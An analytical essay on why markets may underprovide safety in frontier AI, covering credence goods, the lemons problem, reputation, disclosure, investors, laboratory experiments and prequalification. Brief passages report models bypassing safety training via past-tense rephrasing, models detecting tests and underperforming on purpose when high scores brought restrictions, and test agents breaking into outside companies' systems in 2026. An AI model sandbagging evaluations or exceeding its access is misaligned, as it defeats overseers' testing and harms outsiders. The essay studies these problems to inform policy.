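# Markets and regulation for AI safety when buyers cannot judge it

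## What can buyers of frontier AI not see?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. These models can do many kinds of task, from summarising documents to writing software and operating a computer. Consumers, firms and public bodies all use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that at least 700 million people use a leading system every week.

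A buyer, meaning anyone who chooses an AI system for use, can easily find out what the system costs. It is much harder to find out how likely the system is to fail badly in an untested situation, and the developer usually knows more about this than the buyer does. Economists call this difference in knowledge an information asymmetry. Safety here means a tolerably low risk that the system harms its users or anyone else, through malfunction or misuse.

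In most industries, the market helps keep products safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at the AI company OpenAI, sets out the standard account. If companies and consumers both have accurate information about a product's safety, consumers will refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it, and the company that releases it will also lose its reputation. Companies therefore have a financial reason to make their products safe. This account assumes that buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones and that they are the people who get hurt, and both assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI.

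### What a buyer can check, and when

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by how buyers learn their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which the shopper can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the drinker learns after opening the bottle. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

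Sellers seem to take advantage of buyers who know less than they do. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which an ordinary person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. We would expect this gap if informed patients turn down operations that uninformed patients accept, but it doesn't prove fraud, because doctors may like surgery less than other people do.

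A single AI system has qualities of all three kinds. Price and speed are search qualities, which a buyer can check in a short trial. Everyday accuracy is mostly an experience quality. A firm that uses a model to process invoices will know within weeks how often its staff have to correct the results. But this depends on the user. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, and a patient without medical training might never recognise such an answer as wrong.

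Resistance to rare or severe failure is mostly a credence quality, one that buyers cannot judge even after use. Suppose, for illustration, that one system fails severely once in 100,000 tasks, a rival fails ten times as often, and failures are independent. A firm that runs 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no severe failure on the safer system. On the rival, it still has a 37% chance of seeing none, in which case it will conclude that it chose well. To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than one in 100,000, a buyer needs roughly 300,000 tasks without a severe failure, and has to be sure it would have noticed one. Bengio and colleagues describe the best systems as improving significantly from month to month, so the developer may well have replaced the model by then. A clean record with one version is weak evidence about the next.

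A car owner can at least see whether the car runs after a repair, so a mechanic who does too little gets caught, and the owner mostly worries about paying for too much work. The buyer of an AI system has the opposite worry, that the system isn't safe enough, and a system that has caused no trouble so far may still carry a lot of hidden risk.

In the model that Dulleck and Kerschbamer built to unify the theory of credence goods, competition alone can make expert sellers honest under certain conditions. Customers must resemble one another, and diagnosis and repair must be much cheaper to buy together than separately. In addition, either customers must be able to verify what the seller did, or a liability rule must protect those who receive too little. Every earlier contribution they reviewed assumed one of these two safeguards, explicitly or implicitly. Both are difficult to provide for frontier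 AI, because developers keep much of their safety work confidential and, as Bengio and colleagues note, harms are difficult to trace back to a particular design choice.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

Most later work on what happens to sellers of good products when buyers cannot recognise them starts from the answer Akerlof (1970) gave in *The Market for "Lemons"*. His example was the used car, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its account of the Nobel prize he shared that year, judged the article probably the most important single contribution to its literature.

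The mechanism works just as well with AI systems and made-up prices. Say that a safe system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply, while an unsafe system is worth 40 and costs 30. If buyers could tell the two apart they would choose the safe one, since it creates a gain of 20 against a gain of 10. Now suppose that they cannot, and that half the systems on offer are safe. A system picked blindly is worth

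½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70

to the buyer, who will therefore pay no more than 70. A supplier of safe systems needs 80 to cover its costs, so it leaves. Buyers realise that only unsafe systems remain, and the price settles somewhere between 30 and 40. Each buyer ends up with the worse deal, although a better one was available at a price that both sides would have accepted. Economists call this adverse selection: good products leave a market because buyers who cannot tell quality will pay only for the average.

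Safe suppliers can survive if a large enough share of systems is safe. If that share is q, buyers will pay up to 40 + 60q, which covers the safe supplier's cost of 80 only when q is at least two thirds.

Even above that line, the market is fragile. With 80% of systems safe, buyers pay up to 88. At that price, a safe supplier earns 8 on each sale and an unsafe supplier earns 58. If one of 100 equal suppliers switches from unsafe to safe, it spends an extra 50 per system and raises the price buyers will pay by 0.6 for all 100 suppliers. Akerlof made the general point that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers. This problem is worse for AI than for used cars because a developer can choose to spend less on safety, while a car's owner is stuck with the car he has.

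In Akerlof's own model, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at exactly its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times that. At any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars with quality below p, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at three quarters of p, which is less than the price. At a lower price, owners withdraw the best remaining cars, which lowers the average again. No cars are sold at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

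Akerlof's model shows that a market can fail this way even when every buyer is rational and every trade would benefit both sides. It does not predict that the market for AI will fail. Akerlof said he chose used cars to make the idea concrete and did not claim the example was realistic, and used cars do sell. His real-world evidence came largely from insurance. In a 1956 survey of 2,809 American families, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. The gap could reflect insurers' fear that older people who still want cover expect to need it. It could also reflect the fact that employers bought much of the insurance and older people had retired.

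Akerlof also listed institutions that help such markets work. A guarantee moves the risk of bad quality from the buyer to the seller. A licence, such as a doctor's, sets a minimum standard. A brand name lets customers retaliate against bad quality by no longer buying. Most frontier AI comes from a few well-known companies with a great deal of reputation to lose, unlike the anonymous used-car seller. Still, customers can only punish a failure that they notice and can trace to the right company, so reputation works for experience goods but much less well for credence goods. How far it can substitute for buyers' knowledge in this market is partly an empirical question, and researchers have run an experiment with a simulated AI market that bears on it.

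### Hidden quality and harm to others

In the lemons problem, buyers want safety and would pay for it, but cannot see it. People often confuse this with an externality, where the harm falls on someone who took no part in the purchase. Better information does not solve the problem of externalities.

The example so far has assumed that the buyer bears the whole loss from an unsafe system, which is worth 60 less than a safe one. Safety costs an extra 50, so a buyer who can see it will pay for it. If the buyer instead bears only half the loss, 30, and strangers bear the other 30, the unsafe system is worth 70 to the buyer. When both systems sell at cost, the unsafe one leaves the buyer 40 better off and the safe one only 20, so even a fully informed buyer picks the unsafe one. Counting the strangers' loss, the unsafe system yields a net gain of 10 and the safe one a gain of 20, so the buyer's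 sensible choice leaves society 10 worse off.

A small share of harm to others is enough to change the decision. With these figures, an informed buyer pays for safety only while bearing at least 50 of the 60 in damage, and chooses the unsafe system if more than a sixth falls on others.

Real cases of harm to outsiders are easy to find. Askell and colleagues point to software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant is risky to release before trial. When this software is biased, it harms the accused rather than the purchaser. Bengio and colleagues cite AI tools that produce intimate images of people without their consent. Some possible victims, such as the future generations that Askell and colleagues mention, have no way to push back.

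The two problems call for different remedies. A perfectly accurate safety label would fix the lemons problem but would not help the defendant or the person in the image. Charging developers for harm to strangers would not fix the lemons problem. In the example, a charge of 30 would raise the cost of an unsafe system from 30 to 60, enough to make an informed buyer switch to the safe one. But if buyers cannot tell the systems apart, a developer still saves 20 by supplying the unsafe system at the same price. Frontier AI has both problems, so a policy that works well on one can leave much of the damage in place.

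### What developers and regulators may not know

So far we have assumed that the developer knows exactly what it is selling, which is partly realistic. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. They also have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they sell. Outsiders cannot check much of this by building their own version, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

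The developer's knowledge is also limited, which creates a third gap, separate from hidden quality and externality. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries can often show that a system meets a numerical reliability target. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet do this for a general-purpose model, and often cannot trace why a particular input led to a particular output. Developers instead test models before release, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in those tests and how they behave in use. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

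Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, often use multiple-choice questions that models can answer correctly through shortcuts. They can also miss a defect entirely. In one study that the report describes, language models adjusted to sound warmer and more empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A buyer comparing those scores would have had no reason to choose the more reliable versions. In a separate medical study, models with strong benchmark results still produced unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

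Testers can also probe a model by attacking it, a practice called red-teaming. This catches problems that a fixed set of questions misses, because the attackers can adapt to the model. But results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make, and a team that finds nothing may just have had too little time or access. Teams can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they can miss even simple attacks. Researchers got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

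A newer difficulty is that models can sometimes recognise a test. In an evaluation that suggested high scores would have bad consequences, OpenAI's o3 model produced written reasoning that considered whether the task was a test and raised the option of doing badly on purpose. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. These settings were contrived, and it is unclear how often anything similar happens elsewhere. Crash tests are useful to car buyers because a car cannot detect the test and behave differently, but evaluators of AI can no longer count on this.

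Testing is still useful, since a worrying result is good evidence and worth acting on. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But buyers want to rely on reassuring results, which are much weaker evidence.

Akerlof observed that when buyers and sellers hold the same estimates of quality, trade goes ahead at a price that reflects expected quality, and good products stay on the market. So if developers knew as little about safety as their customers, the lemons problem would ease, but the risk would remain and nobody would know where to spend money to reduce it. Askell and colleagues expect overconfident companies to underinvest in precautions, and regulators who cannot measure a risk to regulate it too strictly or too leniently. Developers and regulators may also hold different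 beliefs about the same model, which is one argument for releasing AI in stages.

### Acting before harm or after it

Governments and private bodies can address these problems before harm occurs, through testing or approval (ex ante instruments), or afterwards, through damages or fines (ex post instruments).

Most of the candidates are ex ante:

- Under prequalification, a gatekeeper checks suppliers against minimum criteria before they may bid or sell to the buyers it serves.
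- Under certification, a third party attests that a product or organisation meets a standard, and buyers may heed the certificate or ignore it.
- An independent verification organization is a private body that government licenses or designates to check AI developers against a public safety standard.
- Staged regulation allows a wider release only after evidence from a more limited one.

Liability is the main ex post instrument. It makes the injurer pay for harm, either only when the injurer took too little care (negligence) or regardless of care (strict liability). Insurance is both ex ante and ex post, since an insurer sets its premium and conditions before any harm and pays claims after it. Risk-based regulation is also both, since it can include tests before release and fines later. Its duties grow with the assessed risk of a system or the size of its developer.

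Ex ante rules, which apply before harm occurs, and ex post rules, which apply after it, differ partly in who needs to know what. An ex ante check is only as good as someone's ability to measure the risk in advance, and the state of testing makes that ability doubtful. An ex post rule doesn't require that prediction, but a court has to trace the harm to a developer, and the victims have already suffered it. Askell and colleagues warn that waiting to see which systems fail is especially worrying when a failure could be irreversible or catastrophic.

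It matters just as much whom an instrument protects. A health ministry that screens AI suppliers for its hospitals may check closely for errors that would hurt patients, but it has less reason to check whether the same model could help someone break into a bank, unless the criteria require it.

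## Do buyers reward safer developers without regulation?

Many markets survive even though buyers cannot judge what they are buying, and economists have two main explanations for what keeps at least some sellers honest. One is that sellers protect their reputation because it is worth more to them than the money they could save by cheating. The other is that good sellers voluntarily prove their quality, and buyers learn to distrust those who don't. Investors may add pressure too, because an unsafe product can cost them money. These mechanisms work only under certain conditions, and we can check whether frontier AI meets them.

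### Reputation has to pay

A seller that cheats saves money now but loses customers later. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that the threat of losing customers deters cheating only if the seller makes a profit on each honest sale, because a seller that barely covers its costs loses nothing when customers leave. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium above cost to keep the seller honest.

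The made-up prices from the lemons example show how large the premium must be. A safe system costs 80 to supply and an unsafe one costs 30, so a supplier that secretly switches to the unsafe one saves 50 per system. Suppose it sells each customer one system a year, and customers discover the switch at the end of the year and never return. At an interest rate of 10%, a profit of 5 a year forever is worth 50 today, so the price must be at least 85 for the supplier to gain nothing by switching.

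*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) explains why competitors don't undercut a price of 85 until the premium disappears. A new supplier has no reputation, so buyers will pay it only 30, the cost of an unsafe system. If it supplies a safe system, which costs 80, it loses 50 in its first year. The premium of 5 a year is a 10% return on that investment, just enough to make it worthwhile.

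So far the customers always catch the cheat. Now let d be the probability that they notice a year of cheating and blame the right company, and let r be the interest rate. Cheating gains the supplier 50 now but puts future profits worth (p − 80)/r at risk, where p is the price. Honesty pays when d × (p − 80)/r is at least 50, which means

p ≥ 80 + 50 × r/d

With r at 10%, the necessary price rises from 85 to 90 if the chance of detection is 50%, and to 130 if it is 10%. The buyer won't pay more than 90 for a safe system, which is worth 100 to them, because an unsafe system sold at its cost of 30 already offers a gain of 10. Reputation therefore keeps this supplier honest only if customers have at least a 50% chance of catching it each year.

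Everyday accuracy probably meets this condition. Rare failures may not, because a customer can use an unsafe system for a long time without seeing one. A customer who does see one may dismiss it as bad luck, since safe systems also fail occasionally. But customers can share what they know, and journalists and researchers look hard for failures at famous companies. Together they may catch a cheating developer that no single customer would, at least when the failure is easy to trace.

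Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that buyers of AI would usually know too little to discipline developers. Customers cannot evaluate a complex AI model any more than passengers can evaluate the software in an aircraft. They also cannot put pressure on companies that spend too little on safety if they don't know which companies those are.

Reputation also depends on how much a company values future profits. A company that fears a rival will overtake it next year may discount them heavily. At an interest rate of 50%, the necessary price in the example is 105 even if customers always detect cheating. Askell and colleagues describe how competition can make this worse. If one developer cuts its safety work to release sooner and its rivals cut theirs to keep up, all of them may end up with riskier systems and roughly the same competitive positions.

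They qualify this argument by noting that being first may be worth little, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they call a worst case because many people who work at these companies care about the effects of their products. They then ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market forces together make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures. The drug industry's record therefore does not show that reputation alone would be enough to prevent such a race.

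Companies can also protect a shared reputation by agreeing on industry-wide rules. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, point to American railroads, which used a private body to standardise time zones, track gauges and signals. These standards solved coordination problems, so a railroad that ignored them would mostly have hurt itself, whereas an AI developer that quietly skips a safety test may gain from it. Hadfield and Freedman note that self-regulation has no real enforcement beyond damage to reputation, so it shares reputation's weakness. They also warn that voluntary rules can reduce political support for binding ones.

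### Silence as bad news

Buyers may not need to detect low quality themselves. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed how sellers might reveal their quality without being forced to.

If five developers sell systems worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to buyers, and none publishes its safety results, buyers pay the average of 60. The best two developers can charge more by publishing, so they do. The average among the remaining three is now 40, so the developer at 60 publishes as well. The average then falls to 30, so the developer at 40 publishes too. Only the worst developer hasn't published, so buyers know its system is worth 20. Economists call this unraveling.

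The argument assumes that publishing is free and that buyers can trust what they read. If publishing costs a developer 15, the one at 40 will not publish, since it would gain only 10. The best three can still identify themselves at a cost this small, so cost alone may not weaken the argument much.

Developers have more reason to stay silent when buyers do not know whether they ran the test. Buyers can treat silence as bad news only if they know the developer has results to hide. Suppose half of the developers at each level of quality never ran the test. A silent developer may then have had a bad result or no result, so buyers will pay about 51 for its system. Developers that know their systems are worth 20 or 40 will stay silent and collect 51. This is a realistic worry for frontier AI, where good tests for many risks do not exist and outsiders rarely know which tests a company ran.

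The other problem is trust, because a seller can publish flattering results and leave out the rest. Buyers therefore need to know what a full set of results would look like. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points out that sellers in real markets also delay bad news, bury it or make their products harder to compare. The paper sees the same opportunity in AI, where a company can advertise the benchmarks on which its model does well.

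Evidence from other industries is mixed but fairly encouraging about disclosure that somebody requires or checks. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades, their practices improved and customers moved to the cleaner ones. Food companies with healthy products tended to publish nutrition information voluntarily, while those with unhealthy products often did not. When labels became mandatory, they changed what people bought. Public report cards on health care influenced patients' choices, but also encouraged providers to select patients by risk, which can improve a score without improving the care. Most of this evidence comes from experience goods, which customers can judge after using them. We should expect less from labels on credence goods, because customers never find out whether the label was right.

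### What investors would notice

Investors have more money at stake than most customers and can hire experts to inspect a company before they buy into it, which is called due diligence. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) list due diligence as one of four ways markets could push developers towards safety, along with insurance, auditing and procurement standards. They argue that companies buying AI already worry about risk, so developers who can show lower risk should find it easier to win customers and capital. They do not claim that market forces can protect society without regulation.

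Business customers evidently care about some of the risks that AI poses to them. Moreira Tomei and colleagues report that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to the use of AI in large firms. To keep up sales, AI providers have even offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses from certain claims.

To describe how investors respond to risk, Moreira Tomei and colleagues use a standard formula:

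risk-adjusted value = E − λσ

Here E is the expected return, σ (the standard deviation) measures how widely returns might vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that variation. A project with an expected return of 100, a σ of 40 and a λ of 1 is worth 60. If better safety work reduces σ to 20, the value rises to 80, which gives the developer a reason to do the work.

But E includes only the investor's own gains and losses, unless someone deliberately adds the harm to others. If the same project imposes an expected cost of 80 on strangers who cannot make the company pay, it is still worth 60 to the investor. Due diligence can therefore reveal this harm without giving anyone a financial reason to prevent it.

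Poor information also distorts λ itself. Moreira Tomei and colleagues model this by multiplying λ by e^(sI), where I is the information gap and s is the investor's sensitivity to it. They plot the result for two values of s. With an information gap of 1, the value of the project above falls to about 34 when s is 0.5 and rises to about 76 when s is −0.5. The formula doesn't determine whether s is positive or negative, so poor information might make investors too cautious or too bold. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suspect that investors become too bold when a technology is in fashion.

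Their main example of investor pressure is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, and its market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%. They credit investors with pushing the company to disclose more and improve its safety afterwards. This shows that investors react strongly to a disaster, but it is weak evidence that they would make companies safer without regulation, because everyone could see the oil and the law made BP pay for it. Investors also applied the pressure after the damage, although they had the same financial reason to look for safety problems before it.

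The video-call company Zoom is a second case. When its use surged during the COVID-19 pandemic, critics pointed out its weak encryption. Zoom hired outside security firms to examine its product and added end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the participants from reading a call. The market seems to have worked here, but outsiders had exposed the flaw, and it threatened the privacy of Zoom's own customers. Customers would not have the same reason to complain about a flaw that endangers only strangers.

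Moreira Tomei and colleagues think that standard disclosures would make all four mechanisms work better. Developers might report how much computing power they use for safety each quarter, or the results of attacks on their own models. The aim is to avoid a problem with ethical investment funds, whose inconsistent measures let companies look responsible without changing much. Common measures would help, although money spent on safety is much easier to compare than safety itself. If the standard is voluntary, the least safe developers can also choose not to disclose anything.

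### A simulated market for AI

Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose when some of the available AI systems are bad. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 yes-or-no decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about £0.10, for every correct answer. After each decision, they learned whether the answer was right and saw a new set of ten systems.

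A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. This share stayed the same throughout, but the researchers did not tell participants the number. For each share, one group of 50 people saw only the systems' names, and another group of 50 also saw an accuracy score, as in a benchmark. A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems had high scores because their hidden weakness lay in their training data. A final group of 30 people chose among nine bad systems and one good one. They saw both accuracy and data quality, so they could identify the good system with certainty.

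Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people deciding alone to be right about 55% of the time, which would earn 16.5 coins per decision. The table compares this with the expected earnings from delegation, calculated from the systems' accuracy. The third column assumes that participants choose only among high-scoring systems. The last column combines participants who saw scores with those who did not.

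| Bad systems in ten | Expected coins when choosing blindly | Expected coins when using the scores | Decisions that participants delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.3 | 24.2 | 60% |
| 6 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 48% |
| 9 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 33% |

People who chose blindly should have delegated to AI when three systems were bad and answered for themselves when six or nine were. They delegated less when more systems were bad, but the change was far too small, so they used AI too little when most of it was good and too much when most of it was bad. They also overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Thirty rounds of immediate feedback barely improved their choices or their estimates.

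The accuracy scores had no significant effect on how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. Over each set of ten decisions, participants who saw scores earned 36 more coins when three systems were bad and 24 more when six were, or roughly one more correct answer out of ten. Without scores, participants earned about 39 fewer coins per set when six systems were bad than when three were. Scores made up about 25 of those coins, so a partial label can be worth having.

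With nine bad systems, the gain was only 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. A small gain is expected, since three of the four systems with high scores were bad. If bad products can pass a benchmark, it is least useful when many products are bad, which is also when buyers need it most.

Full information helped much more, adding 91 coins per set compared with no information. But participants with full information still delegated only about 58% of their decisions, although they could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time. They each earned about 147 coins less than if they had delegated everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, liked being in control or still distrusted AI, but the experiment did not test these explanations. Even a developer that could prove its quality perfectly would therefore have missed many sales that would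 have benefited buyers.

The experiment measures ordinary accuracy, which is very different from safety against catastrophes. On a yes-or-no question, doing the opposite of what a system with 15% accuracy recommends would be right 85% of the time. Participants saw every mistake immediately and bore the full loss themselves. Buyers who face rare failures, or failures that hurt other people, would probably do worse.

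Developers also could not improve their systems, change their prices or leave the market, and none could earn a reputation because systems were constantly replaced. The results therefore show how buyers use information, but not whether better-informed buyers would lead developers to invest more in safety.

### Reputation, competition and liability in the laboratory

An older experiment let sellers respond. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested the theory of credence goods on 936 students in 2011. Each group had four buyers and four sellers who traded for 16 rounds. In every round, a buyer had either a minor or a serious problem, with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. The seller then provided either a cheap treatment, which cost 2 and solved only the minor problem, or an expensive one, which cost 6 and solved either problem. A solved problem was worth 10 to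 the buyer and an unsolved one nothing. Sellers set their own prices, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer switched four conditions on and off, which gave 16 versions of the market:

- Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem.
- Under verifiability, the buyer could see which treatment the seller had provided, so the seller could not charge for the expensive one while supplying the cheap one.
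- With reputation, buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before, though they could not see how it had treated others.
- With competition, buyers could compare the prices of all four sellers and choose among them.

The next table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that each version of the market achieved.

| Protection for buyers | No reputation or competition | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
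|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability had by far the largest effect. Verifiability had no effect without reputation or competition, although theory had predicted that it would work as well as liability. Sellers mostly chose prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, and 60% of the buyers who traded and had a serious problem received the cheap treatment.

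The first row is closest to a market that relies on reputation and competition alone. Reputation made buyers more trusting, raising the share who traded from 45% to 63%, but it did not improve sellers' behavior. Sellers gave the cheap treatment to 56% of buyers who needed the expensive one, compared with 53% without reputation. Buyers earned an average of 0.75 per round, less than half of what they would have received by not trading. Competition lowered prices and increased trade further but did not improve treatment.

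These results match the calculation about detection. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on experience goods, where buyers always noticed cheating. Reputation had a large effect in those experiments. In the credence goods market, a seller could give every buyer the cheap treatment and go undetected whenever the buyer's problem was minor. A good reputation was therefore worth less, and sellers did less to protect it.

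The second row is somewhat encouraging for markets. When buyers could verify the treatment, recognise sellers and choose among them, sellers undertreated only 36% of serious problems, and the market achieved 46% of the possible gains. Reputation and competition might similarly work better in AI if developers disclosed what they do for safety. But 46% is well short of what liability achieved. AI customers would also have to judge whether the disclosed work was enough, whereas buyers in this experiment could often tell from the result.

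Some sellers were honest without outside pressure. In the market with no protections, 27% provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Safety at an AI company may likewise depend partly on the values of the people who run it. But this reassures buyers only a little if they cannot tell which sellers are honest.

In the experiment, liability meant that the software prevented sellers from providing too little. Nobody had to prove harm, find the cause or collect damages, so we should not read the figures for liability as a forecast for real courts. Where liability and competition applied together, sellers earned less than they would have by staying out of the market, so some real sellers might have left.

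### After the incidents of 2026

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 2026, agents that developers were testing broke into outside companies' systems. Unlike most hidden safety problems, these incidents gave customers and investors something concrete to react to, but revenue at leading developers has kept rising.

We cannot conclude from a developer's revenue growth that buyers do not care about safety. Suppose that its revenue grows by 50% in the year after an incident but would have grown by 70% without it. Customers have then punished the developer severely, leaving it with 12% less revenue than it would have had, although its accounts show only growth. New models, lower prices and wider use of AI can all hide a response of this size, and long contracts can delay it.

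Customers may also have had good reasons to stay. The agents were being tested, so a customer could reasonably believe that the product on sale was more tightly controlled. A company that has built its software around one model may find it expensive to switch. It also has little reason to switch if it suspects that the rival's agents would do the same.

The agents entered the systems of companies that had no part in the tests. The harm was therefore largely an externality, and even a perfectly informed customer has little reason to punish a developer for it. If customers did not react, they may have been unaware of the harm, indifferent to it, or correct in judging that they themselves were safe. These explanations call for different policies, and total revenue cannot distinguish between them.

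Researchers could get better evidence by comparing customers of a developer that had a safety incident with similar customers of one that did not, before and after the news. They would need to look at cancellations, renewals, new contracts and prices, and to account for new models released in the same months. To show that buyers ignored safety, they would have to find customers who knew about an incident and had a comparable alternative at a similar price, yet were no more likely to leave than before. Researchers could also run a survey experiment in which business customers choose between pairs of systems that differ only in price and safety record. This would show how much customers say they would pay for a better record, but not whether they would actually pay it.

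Evidence on investors is harder to interpret. If a developer's shares trade publicly, researchers can check whether the price fell relative to similar companies after news about its safety. But a fall could reflect fear of lawsuits, fines or new rules rather than of losing customers, in which case the pressure on the developer comes from the law. Private funding rounds happen too rarely to reveal much about a single event.

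The most useful comparison would be between incidents in which an agent exposes its own customers' data and incidents in which it harms only outsiders. If customers leave after the first kind but not the second, better information could make AI safer for buyers but do little for everyone else. It would also help to examine contracts, because a large customer might stay with its supplier but demand new test results or tighter limits on what agents can do, which revenue figures would not show.

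## Can prequalification screen suppliers on the buyer's behalf?

Reputation and disclosure leave the final judgement to buyers, who often cannot make it. Under prequalification, a gatekeeper judges for them and draws up a list of approved suppliers. A hospital or a city then only has to check the list, but the list is no more reliable than the gatekeeper's ability to tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

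### From criteria to a list

The gatekeeper first publishes its criteria, such as a maximum error rate on certain tests. Suppliers then apply with evidence, which may include test results, internal documents and certificates from other bodies. A careful gatekeeper also inspects suppliers or runs its own tests, because applicants have an incentive to leave out bad results. It adds the suppliers it approves to a list that its buyers may consult or must use. Approval usually expires, so suppliers have to renew it, and the gatekeeper can remove any supplier whose product turns out to be unsafe. The threat of removal gives suppliers a reason to keep their products safe after approval, but only if the gatekeeper continues to check them.

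A gatekeeper can approve a whole company or a single product. Approving a company is quicker and covers everything it sells, but the gatekeeper has to assume that a company that was careful with one product will be careful with the next. Approving each product takes more work but gives buyers better evidence.

With AI, even approving a single product may be too broad, because developers often change a model without changing its name. Suppose approval takes three months and a developer releases a new version every month. By the time the gatekeeper approves one version, the developer has released three more, so buyers must choose between an old model and an unchecked one. The gatekeeper could let small changes through automatically and retest only after large ones, but someone has to decide which changes are small, and the developer knows most about that.

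### How much an imperfect check helps

Suppose that 20 of 100 suppliers are unsafe, and that a prequalification check passes 90% of the safe suppliers and 25% of the unsafe ones. The approved list then has 77 suppliers, 72 safe and 5 unsafe. A buyer who chooses from it at random has about a 6.5% chance of getting an unsafe supplier, compared with 20% without the check. The check also excludes 8 safe suppliers.

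The next table shows what happens if the check catches more or fewer unsafe suppliers but still passes 90% of the safe ones.

| Unsafe suppliers that pass | Names on the list | Unsafe names | Unsafe share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74 | 2 | 2.7% |
| 25% | 77 | 5 | 6.5% |
| 50% | 82 | 10 | 12.2% |
| 75% | 87 | 15 | 17.2% |
| 90% | 90 | 18 | 20.0% |

In the last row, the check is useless to buyers but still shuts out 8 safe suppliers.

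The result also depends on how many applicants are unsafe. If 60 of the 100 suppliers are unsafe, the original check passes 36 safe ones and 15 unsafe ones, so 29% of the list is unsafe. Letting rejected suppliers try again also weakens the check. If each result is partly luck, 58% of the unsafe suppliers will pass at least once in three attempts. In the original example, that would raise the unsafe share of the list from 6.5% to about 13%. A developer that submits several versions of a model until one passes has the same advantage.

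An imperfect check can still keep safe suppliers in a market for lemons. With the made-up prices used earlier, buyers who face an even mix of safe and unsafe systems will pay no more than 70, so safe suppliers, whose costs are 80, leave. If the original check screens that mix, 78% of the suppliers on the list are safe. Buyers will then pay up to 87, and safe suppliers can stay. If the check instead passes half of the unsafe suppliers, buyers will pay only about 79, and safe suppliers leave.

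Nobody knows where current tests of frontier AI would fall in the table. To find out, researchers would need an independent way to tell which approved systems were unsafe, comparable to sending samples of medicines to a laboratory.

### The record in medicines

The World Health Organization (WHO) began prequalifying medicines in 2001 to guide United Nations agencies that were buying treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Many of the countries that received these medicines could not check their quality. *A survey of nongovernmental organizations on their use of WHO's prequalification programme* (Nebot Giralt, Ronse and Ravinetto, 2020) cites an estimate that only 26% of WHO's member states could enforce adequate quality assurance. Patients cannot check either, since someone who stays ill can rarely tell whether the tablets were too weak.

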